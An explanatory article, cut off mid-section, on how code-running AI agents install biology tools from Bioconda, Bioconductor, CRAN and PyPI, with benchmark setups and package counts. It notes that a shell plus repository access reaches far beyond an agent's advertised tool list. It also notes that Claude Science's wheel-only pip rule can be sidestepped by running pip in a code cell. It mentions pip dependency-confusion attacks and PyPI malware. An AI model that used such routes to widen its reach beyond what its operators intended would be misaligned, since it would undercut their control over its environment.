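# Bioconda, Bioconductor, CRAN and PyPI as tool catalogs for AI agents that run code

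## AI agents, packages and repositories

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next. Many agents can write and run programs, and some may also install new software from the internet while they work. An agent could install a great deal of free biology software this way, much of it from public collections called repositories. Four of the main repositories are Bioconda, Bioconductor, CRAN and PyPI. An agent with permission to install from them can use programs that are not on its developers' published list of tools. Such lists range from a few dozen entries to about a thousand. Counting packages can give an estimate of how much biological software the repositories add, if the packages to count are chosen carefully.

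### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, a program that passes some of that text to other software and returns the results to the model. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that analyze biological data, defines an agent as the model plus its harness. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal.

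In each turn of the loop, the harness typically sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model writes some reasoning, then a request to use one of the tools. The harness carries out the request, in some systems only after the user approves it, and adds the result to the text that the model reads on the next turn. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or messages. Rombaut (2026, *Inside the Scaffold*) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use this plain cycle of thought, action and observation as their main control structure.

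The kind of tool determines what the agent can do in a turn. In function calling, the harness provides a fixed list of functions, each a named operation with set inputs, and the model writes the name of a function and a value for each input in JSON, a structured text format. In code execution, the model writes a program or commands for the computer's shell (the text interface to the operating system), and the harness runs whatever the model wrote.

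*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between function calling and code execution with a request for the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and the area of a square of side 5. With function calling, the model sends a separate request to each function, whereas with code it writes one short script that calls both and prints the answers. If the user also wants the area of a triangle and nobody has supplied a function for that, an agent with only function calling has no tool for the job, but one with code execution writes the formula itself.

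Function calling is still dominant in deployed systems, according to Patel and colleagues. They tested 14 models on 309 items from a standard function-calling test, and 11 did at least as well with scripts as with JSON requests. Scripts can have a large advantage when a task needs many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 began dropping JSON calls when a task needed 70 to 72 of them, but its scripts still made every call at 100. Three older OpenAI models did much worse with scripts because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed the scripts.

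However, both versions of each test offered the model the same functions, so the experiment shows only that code is a good format for calling functions already on the list. For biology, it matters more that a shell can run any program on the computer, including programs that install other programs.

### Packages and the places that hold them

Installing scientific software is like installing an app on a phone. A package is like the app, a repository is like the store's catalog, and a package manager is like the store program that downloads the app and sets it up. Scientists and agents mostly install packages by typing a command instead of tapping a button.

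A package is a named, versioned bundle of software that an installer can fetch and set up. Anaconda's *What is a package?* explains that, in the conda system, a build step takes source code, compiles it where necessary, records its dependencies, and produces a single installable file. A repository is a public index from which people install packages. A package manager installs, updates, configures and removes them; conda's *Glossary* gives conda as an example. Python has pip, and the statistics language R has its own installation commands.

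Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, in order to work. For example, a package that plots gene activity may need a second package to read tables and a third to draw. The package manager looks up the dependencies, then the dependencies of those, and fetches them all in compatible versions. This is most of what makes a package manager convenient, but it is also where installations go wrong, since two packages can need incompatible versions of a third. Conda partly solves this with environments, which are folders with their own collections of packages that keep one project's software from interfering with another's.

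Conda can install several tools with one command. An example in the Bioconda documentation creates a new environment containing bwa and samtools, two widely used genetics tools. The user names the packages and the channels to search, and conda installs the packages.

The four repositories differ in language and purpose. Bioconda offers thousands of packages related to biomedical research, which conda can install on Linux and macOS. Bioconductor began in 2001 and distributes free software for analyzing data from biological assays, mostly as R packages. CRAN, the Comprehensive R Archive Network, is a worldwide network of servers with identical copies of R and its documentation, and it checks, distributes and archives add-on R packages on any subject. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* describes PyPI as "the default Package Index for the Python community", and any Python developer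 may publish there. Because CRAN and PyPI, unlike the two biology repositories, cover all subjects, anyone counting their biological packages must first separate them from the rest.

### An agent without an aligner

A common task in biology shows how agents, packages and repositories work together. Most sequencing machines produce millions of short fragments, called reads, rather than reading a genome from end to end. A program called an aligner works out where in a reference genome each read belongs. Nearly all later analysis, such as measuring which genes are active, depends on this step.

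In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw data and a description of the methods from each of 20 published studies, then compared the agents' results with the published ones. One task examines how gene activity changes in the worm *C. elegans* when it lacks the gene *tcer-1*. The agent receives sequencing reads from normal worms and two mutant strains, with three samples of each, and has to align them.

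The agent has five tools: a shell, a Python interpreter, a text editor, a form for requesting access to a web address, and a command that submits the final answer. None is an aligner, and nothing in the list suggests that the agent has anything to do with genetics.

The instructions for the task name the aligner to use, STAR version 2.7.10b. They also list the software already on the machine, which includes Python and R with common data packages, compilers, and several package managers. STAR is missing. (The machine does have Cell Ranger, a suite for single-cell data that aligns reads as part of its own pipeline, so it is not strictly without any aligner, but that is the wrong program for this job.) The instructions then tell the agent to install whatever the methods require, and they approve installs from PyPI, CRAN, Bioconductor and Bioconda in advance. One command is enough:

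`mamba install -c conda-forge -c bioconda star=2.7.10b`

Mamba is a package manager compatible with conda, and conda-forge is a general-purpose collection that many Bioconda packages depend on. Once the command finishes, the agent can run STAR like any other program on the machine, without anyone having to write a function for it or add it to a list.

### Four sets of software

The worm task involves four different collections of software, and much confusion about agents comes from treating one of them as another.

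| Set | Definition | In the worm task |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised list | The tools, packages and databases that a platform's makers say its agent has | Five general tools, no aligner |
| Installed set | The software present in the agent's environment when a task begins | Python, R, compilers, package managers, Cell Ranger; no STAR |
| Reachable set | All software the agent could install from the repositories its environment allows | The contents of PyPI, CRAN, Bioconductor, Bioconda and several others, STAR included |
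| Usable set | The part of the reachable set that the agent can find, install and run correctly for a task | STAR, provided the agent gets it working and runs it properly on the worm data |

Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford, is a curated platform, meaning that its makers chose, wrapped and tested a list of tools for the agent. *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

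Of the four sets, only the usable set lies wholly inside another, because it is defined as part of the reachable set. Advertised lists, for example, include databases, many of which are websites that nobody installs. The installed set in the worm task includes Cell Ranger, which comes from the company 10x Genomics and not from one of the four repositories.

An agent's connectors, its installed packages and the packages it can reach over the network can change independently. Claude Science, a research workbench from the AI company Anthropic, has a separate setting for each. As Anthropic defines the terms, connectors are outside data sources or tools wired into the agent, an environment is a named set of installed packages, and the network allowlist holds every outside host that the agent's code may contact. Adding a repository's address to the allowlist would let the agent reach more packages,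 perhaps thousands, without changing the list of connectors.

The usable set is the hardest to determine because it depends on the model, the task and the environment. Koch and colleagues tested 13 models with the same starting software and repository access, so the reachable set was the same for all of them. The best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the requested results closely enough to keep their biological meaning, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reproduced none.

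Installation problems were only one of many reasons agents lost points, so those scores don't measure the usable set. Agents also did far worse on the largest datasets, for example, and Claude Opus 5 lost points for giving columns the wrong names. Koch and colleagues had another language model label what went wrong in each attempt. The label for failing to get the necessary tools, packages or reference files working was disproportionately common among the lowest-scoring attempts. The benchmark's instructions also name the programs to use, so agents can skip most of the search. An agent given only a biological question must first find out that a program like STAR exists.

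A package can install and run without errors and still give a wrong answer. Fa and colleagues planted misleading files among their test inputs, and in a task that required a bacterial database, the agent used a viral one. Cases like this are why the definition of the usable set includes the words "run correctly."

### Why the tool list misleads

People use an agent's advertised tool list to judge what it can do and how narrow it is, so it matters how many biology tools the agent can reach and how that set compares with the list. Readers who see a list of chemistry functions are likely to expect a chemistry agent. Few would think of genetics on seeing a shell and a text editor, which suggest a programmer's assistant.

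An agent that can only call predefined functions has the scope its tool list describes. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, gives "safety through restricted scope" as the strength of predefined calls. But if one of the listed tools runs code, the list no longer describes everything the agent can do.

Rombaut's study of 13 coding agents counted between 0 and 37 tools per agent, but found that their underlying capabilities are more similar than one would expect from those counts. The part of AutoCodeRover that locates bugs has eight tools, all for searching or reading, so it cannot edit a file or run a command. Another agent, mini-swe-agent, has only a shell, which it can use to do everything those eight tools do, as well as to edit files and run commands. The agent with 37 kinds of action has separate ones for finding a class, a function and a snippet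 of code, all of which a shell user would do with a search command.

The length of a tool list is a poor guide to the scope of an agent that can run code. It is more useful to know whether any tool runs code and whether that code can reach a package repository. If both are true, the agent can do more kinds of biology than its list suggests. For example, a platform with 150 biological tools and one with five general tools can both install STAR if they have access to Bioconda. The first may still be better, since its makers chose and tested its tools.

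## How permission to install packages opens a repository

Installing STAR in the worm task took one line, and the same line with a different name would fetch any other package in Bioconda. Nobody had to approve STAR individually. In both BixBench3 and Claude Science, the developers allowed access to whole repositories by letting the agent's code contact the repositories' web addresses. How much software this adds depends on which kinds of package the installer handles and on any further rules in the environment.

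### One installation, step by step

An agent installs a package by name, and the spelling has to be exact. In R even capital letters count, so a request for "Celldex" won't find celldex, a collection of reference data for identifying cell types. If the agent needs a particular version, it adds the number, as in `star=2.7.10b`. Before installing anything, the agent can check whether it already has the software. Fa and colleagues told their agent to run `mamba list`, which prints the installed packages, and to install anything missing.

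The installer then looks the name up in an index. Conda gets packages from channels, such as Bioconda and conda-forge. Each channel can have separate folders for different kinds of computer, such as 64-bit Linux, plus a general folder for packages that run on any of them. Each folder has an index file that describes every package in it. On a Linux machine, conda downloads only the Linux index and the general one, so it won't find a program built only for macOS.

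The index also records each package's dependencies. Conda turns these and the packages already in the environment into a list of constraints, and a solver searches for a combination of versions that satisfies them all. If no such combination exists, conda reports an error. When two channels offer a package with the same name, conda by default prefers the channel with the higher priority, but it will take a dependency from a lower-priority channel if it would otherwise fail.

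After conda has chosen the versions, it downloads archives of files precompiled for that kind of computer. It unpacks them into a cache and links them into the environment, usually without making a second copy. It also checks for problems such as a full disk, and if a check fails, it restores the environment to its earlier state. The documentation for mamba, the installer in the STAR command, gives the same sequence of reading the index, choosing versions, downloading and linking.

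After installing STAR, a command-line program, the agent runs it by typing its name in the shell, followed by the locations of the reads and the reference genome. To use a library (a package of functions for use inside other programs), the agent's script must first load it, with `import` in Python or `library()` in R. Beginners sometimes install an R package and forget to load it, according to RStudio's *Add-on packages*, a chapter of the R administration manual.

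### Prebuilt files and source code

Conda only downloads files that are ready to run, but the other installers sometimes have to build software from source. A source package contains the program as its developers wrote it. If part of it is in a language like C or Fortran, the installer must compile that part on the agent's machine, which requires a compiler and often extra libraries. A prebuilt package, called a binary in R and a wheel in Python, avoids this step but may run on only one kind of computer.

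The difference matters most for R on Linux. R's `install.packages` command looks for a prebuilt version first on Windows, and usually on macOS, but it downloads the source on Linux. CRAN has historically provided prebuilt packages only for Windows and macOS, according to Posit's *Serving Package Binaries*, and some source packages take hours to build. Posit, a company that makes software for R, offers prebuilt Linux versions of CRAN packages through its package server. BixBench3 agents, which have 24 hours for each task, are allowed to download from that server.

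Compiling can also fail because software outside R is missing. As OSU Code Club's *Getting Started with R* explains, `install.packages` fetches the other R packages that a package needs, but not missing system software. On Ubuntu Linux, users get that software from apt, the operating system's package manager. An agent with access to all of CRAN may therefore be unable to install some packages unless it can also use apt or find the missing library elsewhere.

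### What each installer can fetch

| Installer | Where it looks | What it downloads | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | PyPI, unless the user names another source | Wheels or source code | Software that someone has packaged for Python |
| conda | The channels the user lists, such as Bioconda and conda-forge | Prebuilt archives, in any language | Packages that someone has built for that kind of computer |
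| install.packages | CRAN, and other R repositories if the user adds them | Source code on Linux, prebuilt files where available on Windows and macOS | R packages that work with the installed version of R; no system software |
| BiocManager | Bioconductor and CRAN | The same as install.packages | The Bioconductor release that matches the installed version of R |

Conda is the only one of the four that regularly installs programs that are neither Python nor R packages, such as STAR. It also keeps every published version so that people can repeat old analyses, which is why the worm task can specify STAR 2.7.10b. With `install.packages`, an agent gets the latest version but has to retrieve older ones from CRAN's archive by hand.

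Pip normally installs the newest stable version of a package that satisfies all the constraints. It can also install from a web address, a local folder, or a git repository of source code. The last option gives an agent access to much more code than PyPI alone, since many developers keep Python code in git repositories on GitHub without publishing it as a package. However, pip gives no source priority over another. If a user adds a private index alongside PyPI, pip checks both and picks the best match by version number, so an attacker could get pip to choose their package by publishing it on PyPI under the private package's name with a higher version number. Pip's documentation calls this use of an extra index unsafe.

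BiocManager has the strictest rules about versions. Bioconductor has a new release every six months and R has one a year, so each version of R goes with two Bioconductor releases. By default, BiocManager won't install a release that doesn't match the installed R, but a user can override this. The worm task calls for version 1.50.2 of DESeq2, a package that tests which genes differ in activity between groups of samples. Whether BiocManager supplies that exact version depends on the machine's version of R. The task allows for some mismatch, since agents are instructed to record any version that differs from the one requested.

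A package can be in Bioconductor and still be unavailable to a particular agent. In Bioconductor's own example, a user tried to install celldex in May 2023 and got a message that it was "not available for Bioconductor version '3.18'". The troubleshooting guide lists many possible causes, including a misspelled name, a package too new for the ordinary release, a failed build and an unsupported operating system. Any one agent can therefore install somewhat fewer packages than the repository's total.

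### BixBench3: a general machine with open repositories

Koch and colleagues ran each agent on a Linux machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory, a 500 GB disk and no GPU. The preinstalled software is mostly general-purpose, with Cell Ranger the main exception. Of the ten Python libraries listed, only Biopython and pysam are for biology, and the R packages are for handling tables, plotting and installing other packages. For the worm task, the agent has to add at least fastp, which trims low-quality reads, RSEM, which estimates the activity of each gene, STAR, DESeq2, and two programs for analyzing small RNA molecules.

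The machine also has software for building other packages, including C and Fortran compilers and the development files for common compression, graphics and data-storage libraries. These have little direct use in biology, but they let the agent install many source packages from CRAN and PyPI that would otherwise fail to build.

Besides conda-forge and the four main repositories, the agent may install from the Debian and Ubuntu mirrors, which hold the packages that apt installs. These include system libraries, so the agent can also install CRAN and PyPI packages that failed to compile because such a library was missing. The same permission covers the repositories of several other programming languages, including JavaScript, Rust, Go and Ruby.

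If none of these catalogs has a tool, the agent can request its source code from GitHub or a similar site by giving the exact web address and a reason. A separate language model approves or denies each request. Its prompt lists source code, manuals and reference genomes among the items to approve routinely. The model refuses anything that might reveal the answers, such as the original paper or its processed data.

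These refusals restrict information much more than software. In BixBench3, the reachable set of free software that runs on Linux is about as large as an agent could have. Hardware limits the agent more. For example, it could install a package that needs a GPU but be unable to run it. That package would be in the reachable set but not the usable set.

### Claude Science: small environments and more rules

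According to Anthropic, Claude Science creates two environments when a user first opens it. The Python environment has numpy, pandas, scipy, matplotlib, seaborn and pillow, and the R environment has tidyverse, ggplot2 and jsonlite. These packages handle numbers, tables, images and charts, and none is specific to biology.

When a task needs more than the installed packages, Claude reuses an environment from earlier work or proposes a new one, such as one for single-cell data. The user sees a card with the proposed name and first packages, and decides whether to allow the new environment. By default, Claude can then install from conda-forge, Bioconda, PyPI, CRAN, Bioconductor and two other conda channels. Claude can therefore use all four main repositories, as in BixBench3, although the installed set is much smaller. Claude Science also runs on Windows, but Bioconda should add far less there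 because it supports only Linux and macOS.

Claude Science has no apt and gives the agent no administrator rights, so the agent can't install the operating system's packages, or any R or Python package that depends on one it can't get another way. The loss is probably modest, because conda-forge carries many of the same libraries. It also carries compilers, which Claude can use to build a tool from source and save the result for later sessions. But building from source takes more steps than a single apt command, and any of them can fail.

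The rule for pip is narrower. Claude may install only wheels when it uses pip to add a package to one of its lasting environments. Installation fails if the package, or anything it depends on, has no wheel for that computer and version of Python. Pip also can't install from git repositories, web addresses or local files there. If the newest version has no wheel but an older one does, pip installs the older one, so an agent could run a different version from the one described in the manual it has just read.

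Most Python packages that exist only as source code stay in the reachable set despite the wheel rule. Claude can look for the package on conda-forge or run pip inside a code cell, where the rule doesn't apply. A package installed in a cell disappears when the Python session restarts, which happens after about 30 minutes without activity, so the rule mostly affects how long such a package lasts.

Network settings can have a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Network requirements* lists the web addresses that Claude's code may contact. Users can switch off the groups of research databases, but not the package group, which includes GitHub and the main repositories. An administrator can block access to all the repositories with one setting that disables the network for Claude's code.

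A company can also set up a mirror, its own server with copies of packages. If it mirrors the conda channels, Claude Science stops contacting the public conda addresses, and the agent can install only the conda packages that the company has chosen to copy. CRAN and Bioconductor stay open unless someone blocks them separately. So the packages an agent can install could differ greatly between two people with the same version of Claude Science, depending on where they work.

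### An environment with no installation

Some environments let an agent run code but not install packages. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes a sandbox, an isolated space for running programs, that has no network access and doesn't allow users to add their own libraries. It comes with 138 Python libraries, many more than Claude Science starts with. They cover machine learning, maps, office documents and chess, but none is for biology. The list includes pip, but pip can't download packages without network access.

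In such an environment, the agent can use only the installed packages and code it writes itself. It could still translate a DNA sequence into protein with a few lines of code, or use the statistics libraries to compare gene activity between two groups of samples. It could even write an aligner, but it would have to test the program and make it fast enough for millions of reads, which the developers of STAR have already done for theirs. The sandbox also accepts at most 100 MB of files per request, whereas the smallest dataset in BixBench3 is 7 GB.

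Anthropic's *code execution tool*, a similar product for software developers, lets Claude run shell commands and edit files. Its container has no internet access, so only the preinstalled libraries are available. Claude therefore can't install STAR through this tool, though it can in Claude Science on a Linux computer.

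## What the four repositories hold and how large they are

When an agent may install from all four repositories, the number of packages available to it depends mainly on what people have published there. PyPI, the largest, has more than 350 times as many packages as Bioconductor has software packages. Much of the gap exists because PyPI isn't limited to biology. Admission rules also contribute, since a new PyPI project can be online within seconds, while a new Bioconductor package has to wait for a reviewer.

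| Repository | Latest count | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioconda | 12,321 | April 2026 | All packages in the channel, in any programming language |
| Bioconductor | 2,521 | November 25, 2026 | Software packages in release 3.24; another 1,408 items hold data, annotation, workflows and books |
| CRAN | 25,392 | Mid-October 2026 | Active R packages on any subject; 8,699 archived packages are extra |
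| PyPI | 928,990 | October 30, 2026 | Python projects on any subject |

All four figures count package names, so a package with 50 versions counts once, and a suite with hundreds of functions counts the same as a package with one function. A project can count several times if its developers split it into separate packages. For example, Bioconductor 3.24 (2026) added augere.core, augere.de, augere.gsea, augere.screen and augere.solo, which are all parts of one framework for writing analysis reports.

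Repositories also differ in whether anyone reviews a package before it is published. *categorizing package registries* (2025) classifies CRAN, Bioconductor and conda-forge as reviewed and PyPI as unreviewed. It adds that review can range from packaging and policy checks to security vetting, and that very few projects read source code systematically. Inclusion in a reviewed repository is therefore decent evidence that a package installs, but weaker evidence that its results are correct.

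### Bioconda

A core team and more than 1,800 contributors maintain Bioconda. They mainly write recipes, the instructions for turning a program's source code into a conda package. Anyone may submit a recipe, so a useful tool can be added even if its developers do no work on conda packaging. This is one reason a biology-only collection could grow so large.

Contributors submit a new recipe as a pull request, a proposed change on GitHub. Bioconda's build system then automatically builds and tests the package and posts the results. If something fails, the contributors fix it and the tests run again until everything passes. They can also inspect the finished package before they accept the change.

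The system then uploads the package to Bioconda's channel on anaconda.org. It also puts the package into a container, a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and uploads that to the BioContainers registry. If conda can't find a compatible set of versions, an agent with Docker installed could run the container instead.

Bioconda reviews its packages, but *categorizing package registries* lists anaconda.org, the site that stores them, as unreviewed. An agent that installs from another channel on that site may get a package that only its uploader has checked.

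Bioconda packages have little reason to leave. Anaconda, the company behind the site, gives the channel storage without limits on time or space, so an old tool can stay available after its developers have moved on. A bot helps with the tools that are still active. It watches CRAN, PyPI and GitHub for new versions and proposes updates, which other contributors then review. (It watches CRAN and PyPI because some Bioconda packages also exist there, so the four counts overlap.)

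In April 2026, Anaconda's page for the Bioconda channel listed 12,321 packages, and the ten most recently updated had all changed within the previous ten hours. A 2025 copy of the page listed 11,139, so the channel grew by about 11% in at most 16 months. Bioconda's documentation still gives an outdated count of "over 8000".

Some of the 12,321 packages are not biology programs. For example, the 2025 page includes bioconda-repodata-patches, which holds corrections to the channel's index. Such maintenance packages are probably too few to matter much.

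The counts in the table leave out biology tools that exist only on conda-forge, a general-purpose channel that carries some scientific programs.

### Bioconductor

A core team runs Bioconductor with advice from a technical board and a community board. The US National Institutes of Health funds core development and maintenance, with further support from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the National Science Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon (Doyle and the Bioconductor Core Developer Team, 2025, *Bioconductor Notes, December 2025*). Researchers outside the core team contribute many of the packages.

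A contributed package must pass a formal review before it joins a Bioconductor release. For the release of October 30, 2024, Kern (2024, *Bioconductor 3.20 Release Schedule*) set September 20 as the deadline for new submissions and warned that reviewers might not get to later ones. A developer who misses the deadline may have to wait six months for the next release. An agent could therefore find a very new method on GitHub well before it reaches Bioconductor.

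Bioconductor continues to check packages after admitting them. Its report for release 3.22 gives separate results for installing, building and checking each of its 2,361 software packages on several computers (Bioconductor, 2025). The project is now moving this work to R-universe, a separate system for building R packages, and Shepherd-Kern (2026, *New Package Submission Process*) describes a new submission procedure to accompany the move.

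R-universe rebuilds a package after every change to its code. *The AI transition and the R universe* (Ooms, 2026) gives the example of ragnar, a package for retrieving text for language models. It passed on 13 of 15 combinations of operating system, processor and R version and failed on the other two, both Windows on ARM processors. A single package count doesn't show such differences between machines.

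Bioconductor also emails its package maintainers every year to confirm that they still accept its policies and that their addresses work. The results appear in BiocMaintainerApp, which joined Bioconductor as a software package in April 2026 and so counts toward the total, although it does not analyze biological data.

Bioconductor release 3.24 has 2,521 software packages, 442 experiment data packages, 929 annotation packages, 29 workflows and 8 books. The experiment data packages mostly hold datasets for examples and testing, while the annotation packages hold reference information such as the names and positions of genes. The workflows show how to combine packages in a longer analysis. The data and annotation packages can be essential to an analysis, but they contain little software, so 2,521 is the better count of tools.

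Bioconductor grew from 172 software packages in 2006 to 2,042 in 2021, according to its annual report. Growth since then has been slower, at 23% in about five years. However, the number of new packages per release has recently risen, from 59 in release 3.22 to 94 in release 3.23 and 149 in release 3.24.

Bioconductor also loses packages, sometimes more than it adds. In May 2024, Bioconductor (2024) had 2,300 software packages in release 3.19. The next release added 54 but had only 2,289, so at least 65 must have left in six months. The same calculation gives losses of at least 37 for release 3.23, which Bioconductor published in April 2026 with 2,418 software packages, and at least 46 for release 3.24.

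### CRAN

CRAN's packages cover subjects from cell biology to the regression analysis of Kazakhstan's banks. A small team of volunteers runs the repository with heavy automation. In the last three months of 2025 they received 7,066 submissions, according to Hornik, Ligges and Zeileis (2025, *Changes on CRAN*). About 53% of the final decisions were to publish and 47% to reject. Of these decisions, 62% were fully automated and the rest involved a person.

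These figures include new versions of existing packages, which made up most of what CRAN published that quarter; only 590 packages were new. Developers can also correct and resubmit rejected packages, so CRAN permanently turns away far fewer than half of all R packages. The rejection rate mostly shows that CRAN enforces its checks.

CRAN keeps testing packages after it publishes them. If a package starts to fail, often because R or one of its dependencies has changed, CRAN gives the maintainer a deadline to fix it. If the maintainer doesn't act, CRAN archives the package and removes it from the active list. In mid-October 2026, 114 packages faced such deadlines, according to R Observatory's *Packages*, part of a website that tracks CRAN. Some were already overdue, including epitools, an epidemiology package.

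An active package can still have problems. ADAPTS, which helps estimate the mix of cell types in a tissue, was on the active list even though none of its 13 checks were marked OK on the R Observatory page. ADAPTS was unusual, since 97.7% of packages were passing their checks.

Most CRAN packages should also be fairly easy to build. In August 2026, 78.3% contained only R code and the other 21.7% had parts in a compiled language, according to R Observatory's *Statistics*. The share of installations that involve compiled code is higher than 21.7%, because a package written only in R can still depend on a compiled one.

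CRAN grew slowly in late 2025 and much faster in 2026. Hornik and colleagues counted about 22,791 active packages at the end of September 2025 and about 22,969 at the end of December. By mid-October 2026 there were 25,392, nearly 11% more than at the end of 2025.

The increase came from many more new packages, not from a fall in archiving. By early August, 2,682 packages had joined in 2026 and 1,081 had left, according to R Observatory's *The CRAN archive, year by year*. In the 90 days before mid-October, 1,257 packages were first released, more than twice as many as in the last quarter of 2025. Monthly additions also rose, from 194 in December 2025, according to R Observatory's *December 2025 in CRAN* (2025), to 358 in May 2026, when R Observatory also recorded 270 archived packages.

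### Signal or noise?

Joseph Rickert has published a monthly selection of 40 notable new CRAN packages for years. The work used to take him about a day spread over each month, but he now compares it to running on a hamster wheel. Rickert (2026, *New CRAN Packages*) asks whether the new packages are "signal or noise". He guesses that they have surged because writing some code and sending it to CRAN has become too easy. He puts the surge alongside a chart of app releases, which have risen sharply as AI agents have spread.

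Rickert's impression is that most new packages don't contribute anything to R or its users. His main evidence is that of the 323 new packages he counted in May, 40 had neither a README file (a short introduction) nor a longer guide nor a link to a code repository. (R Observatory's count for that month was 358, so CRAN trackers differ somewhat on which packages are new.) He makes exceptions for packages documented elsewhere, such as in a journal article, and for packages that only support other packages.

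Forty out of 323 is about 12%, well short of most. A package can also have a good README but duplicate an older one, or be well made but useful to very few people. Judging whether most of the new packages are noise would require examining a sample of them closely, and Rickert calls himself an "engaged dilettante" on the question. His evidence does show that the active count includes packages whose purpose is hard to discover. An agent could read their source code, but it would first need a reason to pick them.

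The surge also accounts for at most a small part of CRAN's total. Even if every package added in 2026 were worthless, CRAN would still have most of the nearly 23,000 it had at the end of 2025. In August, 55% of its active packages were more than five years old and 15% were less than a year old.

### PyPI

The Python Software Foundation, a nonprofit, runs PyPI. Anyone with an account can publish a package there with one command, and no person reviews it first. The foundation relies on automatic checks at upload and on removing bad packages afterward.

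PyPI (2025) now automatically flags new projects whose names look like misspellings of existing ones. Attackers use such names to catch people who mistype a command. In 2026, PyPI also tightened its rules on badly formed packages and began to reject version numbers longer than 128 characters. None of these checks tests whether a program works as described.

PyPI limits each file in a personal project to 100 MB by default, according to its *Higher limits for organization projects* (2026). Biology packages that need large reference datasets or trained models will often have to download them from elsewhere after installation. An agent's network settings could then block that download even though the package itself installed successfully.

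Since July 2026, nobody can add files to a PyPI release more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that an attacker who stole a developer's credentials could otherwise have slipped a malicious file into a version that people had trusted for years. The rule also prevents developers from adding a wheel to an older release when a new version of Python comes out. They have to publish a new release instead, which matters for environments like those in Claude Science, where pip accepts only wheels.

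PyPI doesn't review packages in advance, so some malware gets in. PyPI handled more than 2,000 reports of malware in 2025, 66% of them within 4 hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took up to four days. The amount of malware that PyPI's staff removed then rose by 60% in a year, according to Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026). An agent takes a greater risk when it installs an unfamiliar, newly released package from PyPI than from Bioconductor.

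PyPI is growing so quickly that a count from the spring is already far too low. Its home page showed 640,540 projects in May 2025. In March 2026, *PyPI stats 2026* (2026), an analysis by piwheels, a service that builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers, counted 736,344 packages. That count leaves out projects with no released version, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. The home page had reached 843,286 projects by July, and PyPI's count was 928,990 on October 30, with just over 10 million releases.

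PyPI gained an average of about 11,000 new projects a month in 2025. It gained more than 25,000 in March 2026, nearly double the figure for March 2025, according to *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), an analysis on the website of the AI lab Answer.AI. The analysis attributes earlier spikes to spam and malware. PyPI's security engineer Mike Fiedler gave a range of 8,000 to 24,000 new projects a month at a 2026 conference, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook (2026).

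AI agents probably account for some of this growth, although the counts don't show who or what wrote each package. Agents are certainly using the repository more. The foundation's spending on Amazon's cloud was about 69% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, and PyPI (2026) lists package installs by agents as one of the reasons.

According to piwheels, 216,019 PyPI packages, or 29.3%, have only one version. Some are new, and a small tool may be finished on its first release, so a single version doesn't prove that a package is useless. But serious scientific software usually needs corrections as people use it, so a package with only one version is less likely to have had many users who reported problems.

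Package names give some idea of what fills the rest of the index. More than 20,000 begin with "odoo", which is more than Bioconda's packages and Bioconductor's software packages combined. Most of these are add-ons for Odoo, a suite of business software. The term "mcp", short for Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools, appears 13,420 times. One package only displays a message that a program called Red doesn't support the user's version of Python.

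### Whether archived packages can still be installed

CRAN had 8,699 archived packages in October 2026, about one for every three active ones. Archiving hides a package from the ordinary `install.packages` command, but the source code stays in CRAN's archive, and an agent can download and install it from there. CRAN very rarely removes a package outright. In the second half of 2025, it archived 881 packages and removed one.

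Installing an archived package can still be difficult. The agent has to know that the package exists, find the right file and perhaps separately install its dependencies, some of which CRAN may have archived too. If CRAN archived the package because it no longer worked with the current version of R, the agent may also need an older version of R. During the same six months, maintainers got 323 archived packages restored to the active list.

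R Observatory counted 846 packages that had left Bioconductor by August 2026. Packages that leave remain in the older releases. In 2026, the Bioconductor mirror at the Technical University of Dortmund still offered the package index of a 2024 release. To use a package from an old release, an agent would normally have to install the matching version of R, which it could do in a separate conda environment. Bioconductor's documentation also describes BiocArchive, a tool that combines an old release with CRAN packages from the same period.

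Developers can label a PyPI project "archived" to show that they no longer maintain it, but pip can still install it. PyPI does, however, remove malware from the index. A project can also change hands, and a name cited in an old paper could then lead an agent to different software. PyPI handled more than 500 requests in 2025 under its rules for disputed and abandoned names.

An agent can therefore reach archived packages in principle, and including them would raise CRAN's figure to about 34,000. The count without them better reflects what an agent can install with one ordinary command.

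### The raw sum

Bioconda has 12,321 packages, Bioconductor has 2,521 software packages, CRAN has 25,392 packages and PyPI has 928,990, for a total of about 969,000. PyPI makes up 96% of the total, while Bioconda and Bioconductor together make up 1.5%. The counts come from different months, but this affects the total much less than PyPI's growth does. Using piwheels' March figure for PyPI instead of the October one would lower the total to about 777,000.

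This sum is roughly the number of package names an agent with access to all four repositories could give to an installer. It is a poor measure of how much biological software the agent can reach, because it covers every subject and counts some software more than once. Between July and the end of October 2026, PyPI grew by 85,704 projects, more than twice the number of packages in the other three repositories combined. If all of those projects had been add-ons for business software, the sum would have risen by nearly 10% without adding any biology tools.

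## Estimating the biological software without counting it twice

The four repositories contain roughly 969,000 package names, but probably only about 12,000 distinct pieces of software written for biology. Several counts needed for this estimate are missing, so the true number could plausibly be as low as 8,600 or as high as 22,000.

### Two meanings of "biological package"

A package is biological in the strict sense if its developers wrote it for biological data or models, as with STAR and DESeq2. In the broad sense, any package that biologists routinely use is biological, including ggplot2, a general-purpose charting package, and Snakemake, which runs the steps of an analysis in order and is popular in genomics.

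The broad set doesn't contain the whole strict set. A program for a rare kind of experiment may be in the strict set because it was written entirely for biology, but have too few users to be in the broad set.

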